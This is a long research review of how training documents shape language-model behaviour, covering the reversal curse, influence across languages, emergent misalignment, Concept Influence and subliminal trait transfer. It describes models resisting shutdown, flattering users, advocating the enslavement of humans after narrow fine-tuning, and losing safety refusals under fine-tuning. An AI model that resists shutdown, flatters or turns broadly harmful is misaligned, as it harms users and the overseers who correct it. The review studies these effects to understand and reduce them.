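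Their proof concerns a one-layer model, but a simplified version with one couple shows the idea. A table with four entries records how strongly "Alice" and "Bob" as inputs each lead to "Alice" and "Bob" as outputs. Suppose training finds the table with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, a measure of complexity) that fits the data. If the only sentence is "Alice's husband is Bob", the entry from Alice to Bob must be 1, and the entries from each name to itself can stay at 0. If the entry from Bob to Alice is x, the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest at x = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse.

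The added sentences require the entries from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob to be 1 as well. For x up to 1, the norm becomes

$$\sqrt{4+(1-x)^2}$$

and it rises again beyond that, so it is smallest at x = 1. The simplest table that fits now includes the reverse fact, although no sentence stated it. The full proof also assumes that the model represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, so it may not apply to relations that a model represents less neatly.

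The identity sentences in this remedy change what the model learns from the sentence about the marriage. An influence score that treats each document separately could miss this effect.

Other researchers have changed the model itself. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) treat the curse as a failure to bind together information about the same concept, and they built a model that avoids it without specially arranged data. Diffusion language models, which can fill in missing words in any order, may also avoid the curse. Zhu and colleagues trained one that was about equally accurate in both directions. But according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), recent analyses still find reversal failures in these models. A model may be able to represent the reverse fact but fail to retrieve it when asked the reversed question.

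### Newer models

The gap has become much smaller in large commercial models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions asked for whatever the Wikipedia text mentioned second, such as the club where Oasis played their first gig, and reverse questions asked for what it mentioned first, in this case the band. The paper compared the two kinds of question only for facts that the model could reproduce in their original context.

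Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9 percent of direct questions and 74 percent of reverse ones. All but one of the 13 models did better on direct questions. Changing the phrasing had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons, so these models were also robust to wording but sensitive to order. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its gap shrank from 9 points to 2. The newest models in the comparison were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and later ones may do better.

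One likely reason for the smaller gap is that the web states many facts in both orders. Calderon and colleagues instead argue that models learn the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it, since they found reverse questions no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. But a list of options that includes "Oasis" lets the model start from the band and check whether the club fits, which requires only the forward direction. Reasoning before answering could help in the same way, if the model thinks of several bands and checks each one. So these results don't establish that models store facts in both directions.

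### From facts to traits

Another experiment by Berglund and colleagues comes closest to testing a behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama models on instructions for answering particular questions, along with examples of most of the instructions in use. Some models learned instructions that put the question first, such as to answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". These models followed more than 80 percent of the instructions that had no example. Other models learned instructions that put the answer first, such as to answer with "Charlotte's Web" on seeing that question, and followed fewer than 7 percent of those that had no example.

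By analogy, "If someone tries to switch you off, object" might teach resistance to shutdown better than "Object if someone tries to switch you off". But the models in this experiment had to learn a fixed answer to each question, which is more like learning a fact than acquiring a trait.

Descriptions of an assistant's habits are closer to traits. The experiment with the German-speaking assistant Pangolin comes from *Taken out of context* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, and covered seven invented chatbots, each with its own habit. After training on one repeated description of each chatbot, GPT-3 performed the right task at most 6 percent of the time, not significantly above the 2 percent before training. With varied paraphrases, it reached 17 percent. Some paraphrases also put the habit before the name, as in "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", so part of the improvement may have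 come from the order rather than the wording. The researchers did not test the two separately.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model could infer a chatbot's name from its habit. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, without any examples of their behaviour. One of the three, Pangolin, was described as replying in German. When a conversation contained at least one reply in German, the model called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent when there were no earlier replies. It did not identify the other two chatbots, one that gave wrong yes/no answers and one that used words beginning with vowels. The training questions may have linked names and habits in both directions, so the Pangolin result doesn't show that the model reversed what it had learned.

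Traits can also affect one another unequally. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned models to show one trait and measured the change in others. The effect of trait A on trait B correlated only weakly (0.18) with the effect of B on A. This finding concerns traits rather than word order, but it is another reason not to assume that what a model learns in one direction also holds in the other.

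Word order may matter less for traits than for facts. A rare name may appear in only a few sentences, all in the same order, while flattery appears in many texts and in many different orders. A long document also gives the model many chances to learn. If a novel puts a courtier's praise before its description of the king's terrible poem, that passage is in the wrong order to teach a model to praise poems. But the courtier will probably flatter someone again later in the novel, when the model has already read what he is like.

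No published study appears to have tested this directly. A researcher could write stories about sycophantic assistants with the user's poem before the praise in one version and after it in the other, and compare how much training on each version makes a model flatter people in new conversations. The two versions would have to teach the same thing. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always produce a valid reverse. For example, "flatterers praise bad poems" does not imply that people who praise bad poems are flatterers, since they may just have bad taste.

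If the reversed stories worked as well as the originals, that would be strong evidence for the persona account. If they worked less well, that would be much weaker evidence for the phrasing account, because models also fail to reverse facts that they can recognize when reworded.

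## Influence across languages

Translating a sentence, unlike reversing it, keeps the meaning but replaces almost every word, including the stock phrases that paraphrases often leave in place. An English story about a robot that begs not to be shut down shares almost no tokens with a Korean reply that refuses a shutdown, so BM25 would score it near zero. If the story still influences the reply, shared words are probably not the reason.

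### English documents and translated queries

Grosse and colleagues tested influence across languages with two of their English queries, the shutdown reply and the sentence "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". For each query and each of their four models, they took the ten most influential English documents. They translated the queries into Korean and Turkish by hand and measured how much the same documents influenced the translations. In the model with 810 million parameters, the documents had almost no influence on either translation. Their influence grew gradually with model size.

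The growth fits the persona account, but each model had its own ten documents, which weakens the comparison between model sizes. Most of the smallest model's documents for the shutdown reply were word matches, so they would lose their influence on a translation whether or not the model connects meanings across languages. To that extent, the result repeats the finding that the small model relies on shared words.

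The water query is more informative. The small model's top documents often stated the fact when it was a simple one. If they did so here, the model learned from these statements in English but made little use of them in Korean. It may simply have been very poor at Korean, however.

Other features of the test make the increase hard to interpret:

- There were only two queries, and the researchers present the scores as shades of colour, without figures.
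- They selected the documents for their high scores on the English queries. Some of those scores were probably high by chance, and would have fallen on any new query.
- The translated shutdown prompts kept the English labels "Human:" and "Assistant:".
- They did not include unrelated English documents for comparison. English text in general might have more effect on Korean text in a larger model.

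Subtracting a document's influence on a contrasting reply would deal with the last problem. Sindlinger and colleagues used this control with grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Here, the two replies could be a Korean refusal and a Korean reply that consents to the shutdown. Scoring the same documents in all four models would also separate the effect of model size from the effect of the choice of documents.

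### Tracing fine-tuning examples across languages

In *How do languages influence each other?*, Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023) were the first to trace a multilingual model's predictions to training examples in different languages. They fine-tuned the model, XLM-R, on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and whether a product review is positive. Each task had 2,000 training examples in each of five languages. They used TracIn with cosine similarity to find the 100 most influential examples for each of 25 test items per language.

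Predictions usually depended most on examples in the test item's own language, but many of the 100 most influential examples were in other languages. In the paraphrase task, the researchers doubled the training data for one language at a time. Other languages still supplied more than half of the top examples for that language, except when it was Korean.

The training sets for the first two tasks were translations of one another, so the researchers could check whether a model relied on the same example in several languages. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, 58 to 62 percent of the influential examples from other languages were translations of influential examples in the test language. Random choices would match at most 5 percent of the time, because the test language's list of influential examples could include at most 100 of the 2,000 examples. In the paraphrase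 task, 31 to 46 percent were translations.

In one case, the model had apparently learned a distinction that applies in any language, between reorderings that change a sentence's meaning and reorderings that don't. The test item was a pair of Spanish sentences that listed a man's professional societies in different orders. The three most influential training examples were a German pair about the languages someone speaks, and an English and a French pair about a festival's sponsors. In all of these pairs, reordering the list left the meaning unchanged. The examples that counted most against the right answer also had reordered names, but there the new order changed who was whose father or brother.

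This is much better evidence of influence across languages than two translated queries can provide. Retraining without the top 100 examples also lowered the model's confidence in its answers. But these were classification tasks, in which the correct label is the same in every language. A model that replies in Korean must produce Korean tokens, which an English document does not contain. Choenni and colleagues suspect that models share less between languages when they generate text.

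When the researchers left Korean out of the training data, the model still got 74 percent of the Korean paraphrase items right, but only 5 percent of its most influential training examples were translations of the Korean ones that had mattered before. Rankings can change between training runs for other reasons, but the model evidently did not just replace each Korean example with its translation.

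In the first task, a Russian training example had an average influence of 0.641 on Russian test items, slightly less than the 0.667 of an English example. Yet when the researchers looked only at the 100 most influential examples, Russian test items relied most on Russian ones. A list of the most influential examples can therefore make a model look more dependent on one language than the average scores do.

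Little newer work seems to use gradients to trace generated text across languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace, which searches training data for text that matches an answer, to trace a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to moral questions in several languages. For English answers, 96.4 percent of the documents it found came from pretraining. For answers in other languages, a larger share came from later training stages. Because OLMoTrace matches text, it can't detect whether an English document shaped an answer in another language.

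Other researchers vary the mixture of languages in the training data and test what the resulting models can do, as in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026). "Influence" there means the effect of one language on another, and the method does not identify which documents caused that effect.

### Shared concepts inside models

For an English document to affect a Korean reply, the model has to process both partly in the same way. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers looked for such overlap by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They tracked the model's features, patterns of internal activity that each tend to respond to one concept. The same features for smallness and for opposites became active in each language. These activated a feature for largeness, which the model then turned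 into a word in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested whether these features caused the answer. When the researchers replaced "opposite" with "synonym", "small" with "hot", or one language with another inside the model, the answer changed accordingly. Features specific to one language were mostly near the input and output, while shared features were mostly in the middle layers. Grosse and colleagues found the most abstract influence in the middle layers too.

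The concepts a model shares across languages might still be English concepts. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) compared the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions in English and other languages. In 30 of 33 comparisons, the states were closer to the English ones when the model answered correctly in both languages than when it was correct only in English, although only eight of the differences were statistically significant. Inserting English states into the model suggested that most errors arose in the middle layers. English therefore matters in a model trained mainly on English. But *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained small models on five languages, with English making up between 20 and 90 percent of the data. It found shared representations even when no language dominated, so sharing does not seem to require English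 as an intermediary.

A small change in how much of its representation a model shares across languages could greatly change the influence between them. Suppose a layer's input has three entries. The first responds to the idea of survival in any language, the second to English text and the third to Korean text. In a small model, an English story about survival might have the input (1, 5, 0) and a Korean reply (1, 0, 5). The dot product of the two is 1, while the story and an English version of the reply would have a dot product of 26. In a larger model, the inputs might be (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4), so the dot product would be 9 across languages and 25 within English.

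The influence score is also multiplied by the similarity of the errors that pass back through the layer. If the errors follow the same pattern, and we leave out the curvature correction, the story's influence on the Korean reply is about 0.1 percent (1/676) of its influence on the English one in the small model, and 13 percent (81/625) in the larger model. Tripling the shared entry raises the relative influence almost ninety times. This could be one reason Grosse and colleagues saw almost no influence across languages in their smallest model.

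However, two languages can have similar representations without documents in one influencing output in the other. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned only one language. Rotating one model's internal states turned them into good approximations of another's. When the researchers inserted a rotated English state into a German model, its answer to a factual question changed in 85 percent of cases. But English documents had no influence on the German model, because it had never trained on any. Even within a single model, the concept of survival might be represented as (1, 0) in English and (0, 1) in Korean. A rotation would match the two perfectly, but their dot product is zero, so an English document would not change what the model does in Korean.

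A model can use the same part of its network for two languages without matching the concepts they share. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trained models on arithmetic in two languages without any translations to link them. In every condition, the models represented answers in the two languages in closely overlapping internal spaces. But with addition and subtraction as the tasks, only zero lined up between the languages. When the researchers replaced subtraction with choosing the larger number, a task that depends on the order of the numbers, most numbers lined up. What the models learned about sums in one language carried over to the other in the same pattern. A model could therefore connect common ideas such as "danger" across languages long before it connects rarer ones.

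Where a model represents a concept similarly across languages, it can learn part of a behaviour in one language from a document in another. For example, it might learn from an English story that machines object to being shut down, and from Korean text how to phrase an objection in Korean. Influence across languages should then be concentrated in the middle layers, while Korean documents should have the most influence near the output. Researchers could check this by splitting the influence scores for translated queries by layer.

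### Names, mixed-language text and other surface routes

Translation removes most shared tokens, but not all. The model may also have learned to connect the two languages from texts that contain both. The table lists ways that either could carry influence across languages, and how to rule out each one.

| Route | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | "Hal" and "2001" appear in both texts | Put different names and numbers in the document |
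| Loanwords and word fragments | "Robot" is the same word in English and Turkish | Choose a language with a different script, or convert one text to another script |
| Labels and layout | A Korean chat has the label "Human:" | Translate or remove the labels |
| Mixed-language documents | An English forum thread contains Korean replies | Identify the language of each sentence and drop mixed documents |
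| Parallel documents | A web page gives each paragraph in two languages | Drop them in the same way |
| Translated copies | The corpus includes the Korean edition of an English novel | Search for copies with a multilingual embedding model |

Names may explain some of the influence that Choenni and colleagues found. Only about 11 percent of the Korean examples that influenced other languages were entirely in the Korean script, and the rest contained text such as "Danilo Jr." in Latin letters. To judge whether this matters, we would need to know what share of all the Korean examples contain Latin letters, which may also be high.

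Translated copies of a document matter most when researchers retrain a model without it to check its effect. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) describes translated documents as a standard source of multilingual training text. If a researcher removes an English story but leaves its Korean translation in the corpus, the model's Korean replies may hardly change, even if the English story helped shape them.

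In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much models depend on documents that contain two languages. They trained 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch on English paired with German, Spanish or French. For some models, they removed every bilingual document, about 2 percent of the data. For others, they put back only the parallel documents, or only those that mix languages without translating.

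| Training data | Translation quality (BLEU) | Exact answers to questions about a text in another language |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 22.3 | 30.4% |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 | 27.5% |
| Only parallel documents restored | 20.2 | 31.7% |
| Only mixed documents restored | 12.4 | 29.5% |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Models trained without bilingual documents often just repeated the English sentence. When they did translate, they kept the gist but lost details, for example by translating "kids" as the German word for "family".

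The models' internal states suggest why. In a middle layer, a sentence's nearest match in the other language was its translation 93.7 percent of the time when models were trained on all documents, and 92.5 percent when the bilingual ones were left out. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7 to 55.1 percent. Models can evidently learn to match the general meaning of sentences from separate texts in each language, but they rely more on parallel text to match individual words. A general tendency to flatter might therefore spread between languages more easily than a stock compliment.

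Scores on benchmarks of understanding and reasoning barely changed either, but this is weaker evidence. A model can learn to answer German questions from German text alone, and some scores were close to chance. For example, the models judged German paraphrases correctly about 52 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50 percent. All four languages also use the Latin alphabet, so the models still had many shared names and word fragments to connect the languages.

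Older models could be much worse at transferring what they learned between languages without shared word fragments. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) paired real languages with artificial copies in which every word fragment had a new symbol. Transfer between a language and its copy was sometimes poor, although the two had identical grammar and meaning. Transfer was better when the model's embeddings for matching fragments were more closely aligned, with a rank correlation of 0.94 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. These were small models of an older type, so the result may help to explain the behaviour of Grosse and colleagues' smallest model better than that of current models.

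Parallel text may matter for more than translation. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) found that training on the same maths problems in two languages improved transfer more than training on different problems in each. Any influence a document has on replies in another language may therefore depend on many other documents from which the model learned how the languages correspond.

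### Traits that cross languages

The strongest evidence that training in one language changes a behaviour in others concerns toxic text. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models to prefer a non-toxic continuation over a toxic one for each of 24,576 English prompts. They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations per prompt. The chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell on average from 46.8 to 3.9 percent for mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2 to 20.1 percent for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

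The researchers also found a likely reason why English training changed output in other languages. Certain neurons responded to toxic prompts and made toxic words more likely in several languages, and the English training suppressed their activity. The effect of the training was weakest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Across languages, it was stronger where the model's internal states for translated sentences were closer to those for the English originals.

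This was a deliberate attempt to suppress a behaviour the models already had, so it doesn't show that they would acquire a new one in the same way. The continuations became less fluent on average. Other safety behaviours have transferred less well. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which training a model to refuse harmful requests had only limited effects in other languages.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training unevenly across languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data translated into various languages. Some models kept refusing harmful requests when training and testing were both in English, but complied more often when either was in another language. A developer who fine-tuned these models in English and tested them only in English would have missed the change.

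*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* comes closer to studying how a model acquires a trait. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. The researchers fine-tuned models with 3.35 billion parameters on such examples in English and tested them in eight languages, including Turkish, Hindi and Yoruba. Harmful behaviour appeared in all eight and was strongest in languages whose internal representations overlapped most with a direction in the network linked to misalignment. The persona account predicts this pattern for a trait that languages only partly share. But a model with poor Yoruba might also give fewer harmful answers in that language because many of its answers are incoherent.

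The available studies of sycophancy compare finished models' behavior across languages instead of training a model in one language and testing it in another. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that a Qwen model was sycophantic in 64 and 63 percent of cases on two English tests, but in only 10 and 25 percent on the Japanese versions. A GPT model averaged 21 to 23 percent across languages, with little variation. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) proposes counting the prompts on which a model agrees with the user in only one language.

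A model can be more sycophantic in one language than in another without having learned sycophancy separately in each. The fine-tuning data may differ between languages, and so may the prompts. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) found more sycophancy in Hindi than in English in all four models it tested, using prompts adapted to Indian culture. When one of the models was given literal translations instead, its sycophancy was close to the English level. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that the situations described in the prompts mattered more than the language.

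## Fine-tuning experiments on traits

Fine-tuning experiments can show which training examples gave a model a trait, which comparisons of finished models can't. A fine-tuning dataset is small enough for researchers to change it, retrain the model and measure the trait again. Many of these experiments use emergent misalignment, a broad harmful behaviour. As Vetter and colleagues recount, researchers first saw it in a model that they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. The model then advocated enslaving humans. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or financial advice has the same effect.

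The training examples and the test questions cover different subjects. For example, researchers may fine-tune a model on bad career advice and then ask it what it would do as ruler of the world. Words specific to careers can't explain a harmful answer, although a shared tone or stock phrases might.

The stated purpose of the examples matters too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models did not become broadly harmful when the training data said the insecure code was for educational purposes. The persona account predicts this, since someone who writes flawed code as a demonstration is a different character from someone who hides flaws in a client's software. But the result could also occur if the models had learned to misbehave only when a prompt mentions education.

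### Replacing the reply with a direction

*Concept Influence* argues that ordinary attribution works poorly for traits because it starts from a particular reply. In one example, a fine-tuned model advised a user on violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. The groups of training examples that most influenced this reply were about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

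The researchers therefore replaced the reply's log-probability with a measure of how strongly one layer's activity a(x) points along a direction v for a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy, while the model processes a reply x. With the same signs as in the ordinary influence function, the score of document d is

$$I_v(d) = -\,\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(d,\theta)$$

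The score is high if training on the document would increase the activity along v. This should remove one source of word matches. The researchers measured the trait at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers. Later layers can't affect the activity there, so their part of the first gradient is zero, and the prediction errors for the reply's tokens no longer enter the score. But the wording of x still affects the gradient in the earlier layers.

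The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was normal answers. They ranked the examples, removed a share from one end of the ranking, and retrained. Another language model then rated the retrained model's replies for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the trait score. For Qwen's evil score, ranking by Concept Influence worked better than ranking by ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The researchers report a similar advantage for sycophancy and for Llama, although their abstract describes the methods as comparable. Training on only the highest-ranked 10 to 20 percent of examples could produce a worse model than training on all of them. Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full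 insecure-code dataset and about 10 after training on a subset chosen by influence.

It is less clear that the improvement came from avoiding word matches, because the researchers did not measure word overlap. A direction also defines the trait better than a few replies do, since researchers normally derive it from many contrasting examples. Two cheaper methods in the same study suggest that this matters more. Both use the direction but no gradients:

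- **Vector Filter** scores an example by how strongly the model's activity points along v when it reads the example.
- **Projection Difference** subtracts the same measure for the model's own reply to the prompt.

Suppose a flattering training reply scores 5 on the sycophancy direction and the model's own reply would score 4. Vector Filter gives the example 5, but Projection Difference gives it 1, because the model's own reply is almost as flattering. For Qwen's sycophancy, Projection Difference beat Concept Influence on the opinions and the medical advice. The three methods that use a direction mostly agreed with one another more than the two that don't use gradients agreed with ordinary influence functions.

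The methods that need little compute were less reliable when the training data was less closely related to the trait. Vector Filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples among the maths problems, but it worked better than any other method on a real set of conversations. A model fine-tuned on the whole set had an evil score of about 2.3, while one fine-tuned on the 5 percent that Vector Filter ranked safest scored 0.8 and had the same instruction-following score.

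Averaging the gradients of five replies instead of using one reply as the query also made little difference. If the wording of single replies were the main problem, averaging should have helped, though five replies may be too few. A fairer test would give ordinary influence functions an equally well-defined target and then compare the word overlap in the two rankings.

### A query that contrasts replies

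Paulo and colleagues built such a target without using an internal direction, though they did not measure word overlap either. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and did the same with advice about cars and education. They asked each model 44 questions, took ten answers to each, and had another model score the answers for alignment with human values. In the query, they weighted each answer's gradient by the difference between the answer's score and the average score for that question.

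Suppose three answers to a question score 1, 5 and 9, and have weights of 4, 0 and −4 for measuring influence on harmful behaviour. If a training example raises the log-probability of all three by 0.02 because they share a phrase, the weighted changes add up to zero. If it raises the log-probability of the harmful answer, which has weight 4, by 0.03 and that of the others by 0.02, the total is 4 × 0.03 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.04. The weighting cancels much of the effect of shared wording, as does subtracting a document's influence on a contrasting reply.

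The table shows what happened when the researchers removed 20 percent of the career advice and retrained. WildGuard is a classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
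| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing the least influential examples made the model more misaligned, so the harmful examples differ in how much they contribute to misalignment. The differences were larger when the model trained on only a tenth of the data. Training on the most influential tenth produced a share of misaligned answers about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth produced a share about 20 points lower.

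All the examples are bad answers to questions about careers, so subject matter can't explain this ranking. Most of the top ten are absurd. One advises a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to lead research at NASA, and another suggests explaining a career gap with a story about working undercover. The bottom ten are mostly milder, and one of them recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. This fits the persona account, since the absurd advice suggests a more clearly harmful or careless character.

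But ratings of wrongness and overconfidence correlated only moderately with influence, and selecting examples by those ratings changed behaviour less than selecting them by influence. Part of the difference may also come from how well the model learned the narrow task. After training on the least influential 20 percent of examples, it gave bad career advice slightly less than 80 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent after training on all of them.

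Paulo and colleagues also tested whether different harmful answers come from the same training examples. They divided the questions into three groups: everyday advice, safety, and the model's views of the world. Rankings of training examples based on one group predicted which examples would affect answers to the other two almost as well as rankings based on those groups themselves. Advice on burning oil and plans for ruling the world share little vocabulary, so this is good evidence for a shared trait. It doesn't show that the trait is a coherent persona, since a general tendency to give careless answers could produce the same result.

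Different models also ranked the examples differently. For the advice about cars, the rank correlations between most pairs of models were 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between training runs of the same model. For the other two subjects, some correlations were negative. The words and meanings of the examples were the same for every model, so the text alone can't determine which examples matter. Influence also depends on what a model has already learned and how it represents that knowledge.

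### Villains on the web

If fine-tuning strengthens a harmful character already present in a model, the model must have learned about that character in pretraining. Vetter and colleagues looked for texts the model might have learned it from. They fine-tuned four models on harmful advice and copies of the same models on good advice in the same fields, then compared which internal features became more active. They then added the most suspicious features to the activity of normal models. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a single feature for a harmful "jailbreak" persona made 62 percent of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect.

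The researchers then used 23 features that could cause misalignment to rank web documents. The top documents included reports of vigilantes, as well as the texts about villains and domination mentioned earlier. Features for sarcasm picked out texts on many subjects that shared only a mocking tone. A keyword or subject search would probably miss these.

To test whether the documents themselves could cause misalignment, the researchers fine-tuned models on three versions of them. The first was the raw documents. For the second, a language model cleaned up the human text while keeping its content and tone, and each document became the answer to a prompt written to fit it. For the third, a model used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

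Fine-tuning on the raw documents increased the activity of the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases, but the resulting models often produced web-like text instead of answers. The table shows the highest rates Gemma 3 27B reached with the other versions, along with two comparisons.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 35.00% | 5.42% |
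| Cleaned human documents on villains and domination | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Model-written answers inspired by these documents | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Model-written answers inspired by random documents | 3.96% | similar to the row above |

Theme and form both affected how often the model gave misaligned answers. Training on answers inspired by random documents had some effect, perhaps because the method of producing them favoured harmful content. Changing the theme to villains and domination raised the rate of misaligned answers from 3.96 to 10.42 percent. Across the models and settings, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the selected documents as with random ones. But the same themes had little effect in human prose, except when the model also became incoherent.

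The cleaned documents already came in pairs of prompt and response, so the question-and-answer format alone doesn't explain the difference. However, their responses didn't sound like an assistant answering a user. The persona account can explain why this matters: a model can learn what villains are like from a web page about one, but an assistant's harmful answer is evidence that the assistant itself is a villain. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning connects a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role. They could not rule out that the typical phrasing of model-written text caused the difference instead. Comparing the model-written answers with similar ones written by people would help to settle this.

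The training answers also caused misalignment in a model other than the one used to choose the documents. After Gemma 2 was trained on pairs inspired by documents that had activated Gemma 3's feature, up to 10.83 percent of its answers were misaligned. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from a signal that only one model could pick up.

None of this shows that the documents taught the models about villains in the first place. The models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so the documents came from a public collection instead. Ranking documents by activation also can't show what a model learned from them. And a thousand villain stories might have a different effect in pretraining, before the model has learned to be an assistant, than in fine-tuning. For example, a developer might find that fine-tuning on stories about defiant machines has little effect on a model's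 resistance to shutdown, and still not know what such stories did in pretraining.

### Changing the response instead of its weight

Luo and colleagues tried to change how often a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting or doubling influential examples had unstable effects. They also chose 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning data by influence, kept the prompts, and replaced the responses with various ways of declining to answer. The table shows how often each model then declined to answer unanswerable questions.

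| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Examples with the highest influence rewritten | Examples with the lowest influence rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The examples with the lowest influence scores are those estimated to have made the model less likely to decline. Replacing their responses with ones that encouraged the model to answer made it decline less often.

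The influence formula helps explain why rewriting works better than deletion. Suppose an example has an influence of −0.01 on declining, and its rewritten version would have an influence of 0.03. Deleting the example adds 0.01, but rewriting it adds 0.04, because rewriting removes a bad example and adds a good one. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence of the rewritten examples, the lowest scores rose most. This calculation treats each change as small, so it may not predict the size of the effect after retraining.

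The comparison with random examples helps separate words from meaning. In both cases, the researchers drew the new responses from the same set of phrases, so the extra effect must depend on the prompts they follow. The prompts the researchers had chosen by influence score were themselves related to unanswerable questions, such as a request for Alice in Wonderland's social security number. The gains were also largest for the two kinds of unanswerable question that the researchers had used as queries. A model that had only learned to repeat a stock refusal would have refused more evenly across all kinds of question.

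The phrasing account could still be right, because a model could have learned to refuse questions worded in certain ways. Testing this would require unanswerable questions that share few words or constructions with the rewritten prompts.

The method also worked for safety. On one benchmark, OLMo2-7B's score for handling harmful requests fell from 0.841 to 0.631 when the researchers rewrote random examples to comply with such requests, and to 0.416 when they rewrote the most influential ones. Rewriting examples in the other direction made the model safer on several benchmarks but also more likely to refuse harmless requests.

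A developer could treat sycophancy similarly, by finding the conversations that most influence the model's flattery and replacing their replies with honest ones. Deleting the conversations would remove only what the original replies taught, and the rest of the data might still teach the model to flatter. Rewriting is harder for traits with no clear opposite. Refusals are easy to write, but there are many honest ways to discuss a bad poem.

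### Traits transmitted through numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, the training text has no connection with the trait that a reader could see, unlike in the experiments described so far. In a typical experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes it, researchers tell a "teacher" model in its instructions that it loves cats. They ask it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" and discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences and ask for its favourite animal. A student may reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

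No number sequence shares a word or a theme with that reply, so BM25 would find nothing. An influence function might still give the sequences high scores, but the list of top documents would look random.

Several researchers have tried to find out when the effect occurs, and they disagree about what it needs:

- **The same starting model.** Cloud and colleagues found transfer mainly when the teacher and the student started from the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that models can pass on a trait without sharing their initial parameters, training data, size or architecture, but that the effect is usually much weaker. With the same model in both roles, 97 percent of students preferred the animal more than any comparison student did, and the median increase in its probability among them was 35 percentage points. With different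 initial parameters and a different order of training data, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points.
- **LoRA.** *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that the effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did see transfer under full fine-tuning, in a model with 160 million parameters, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary.
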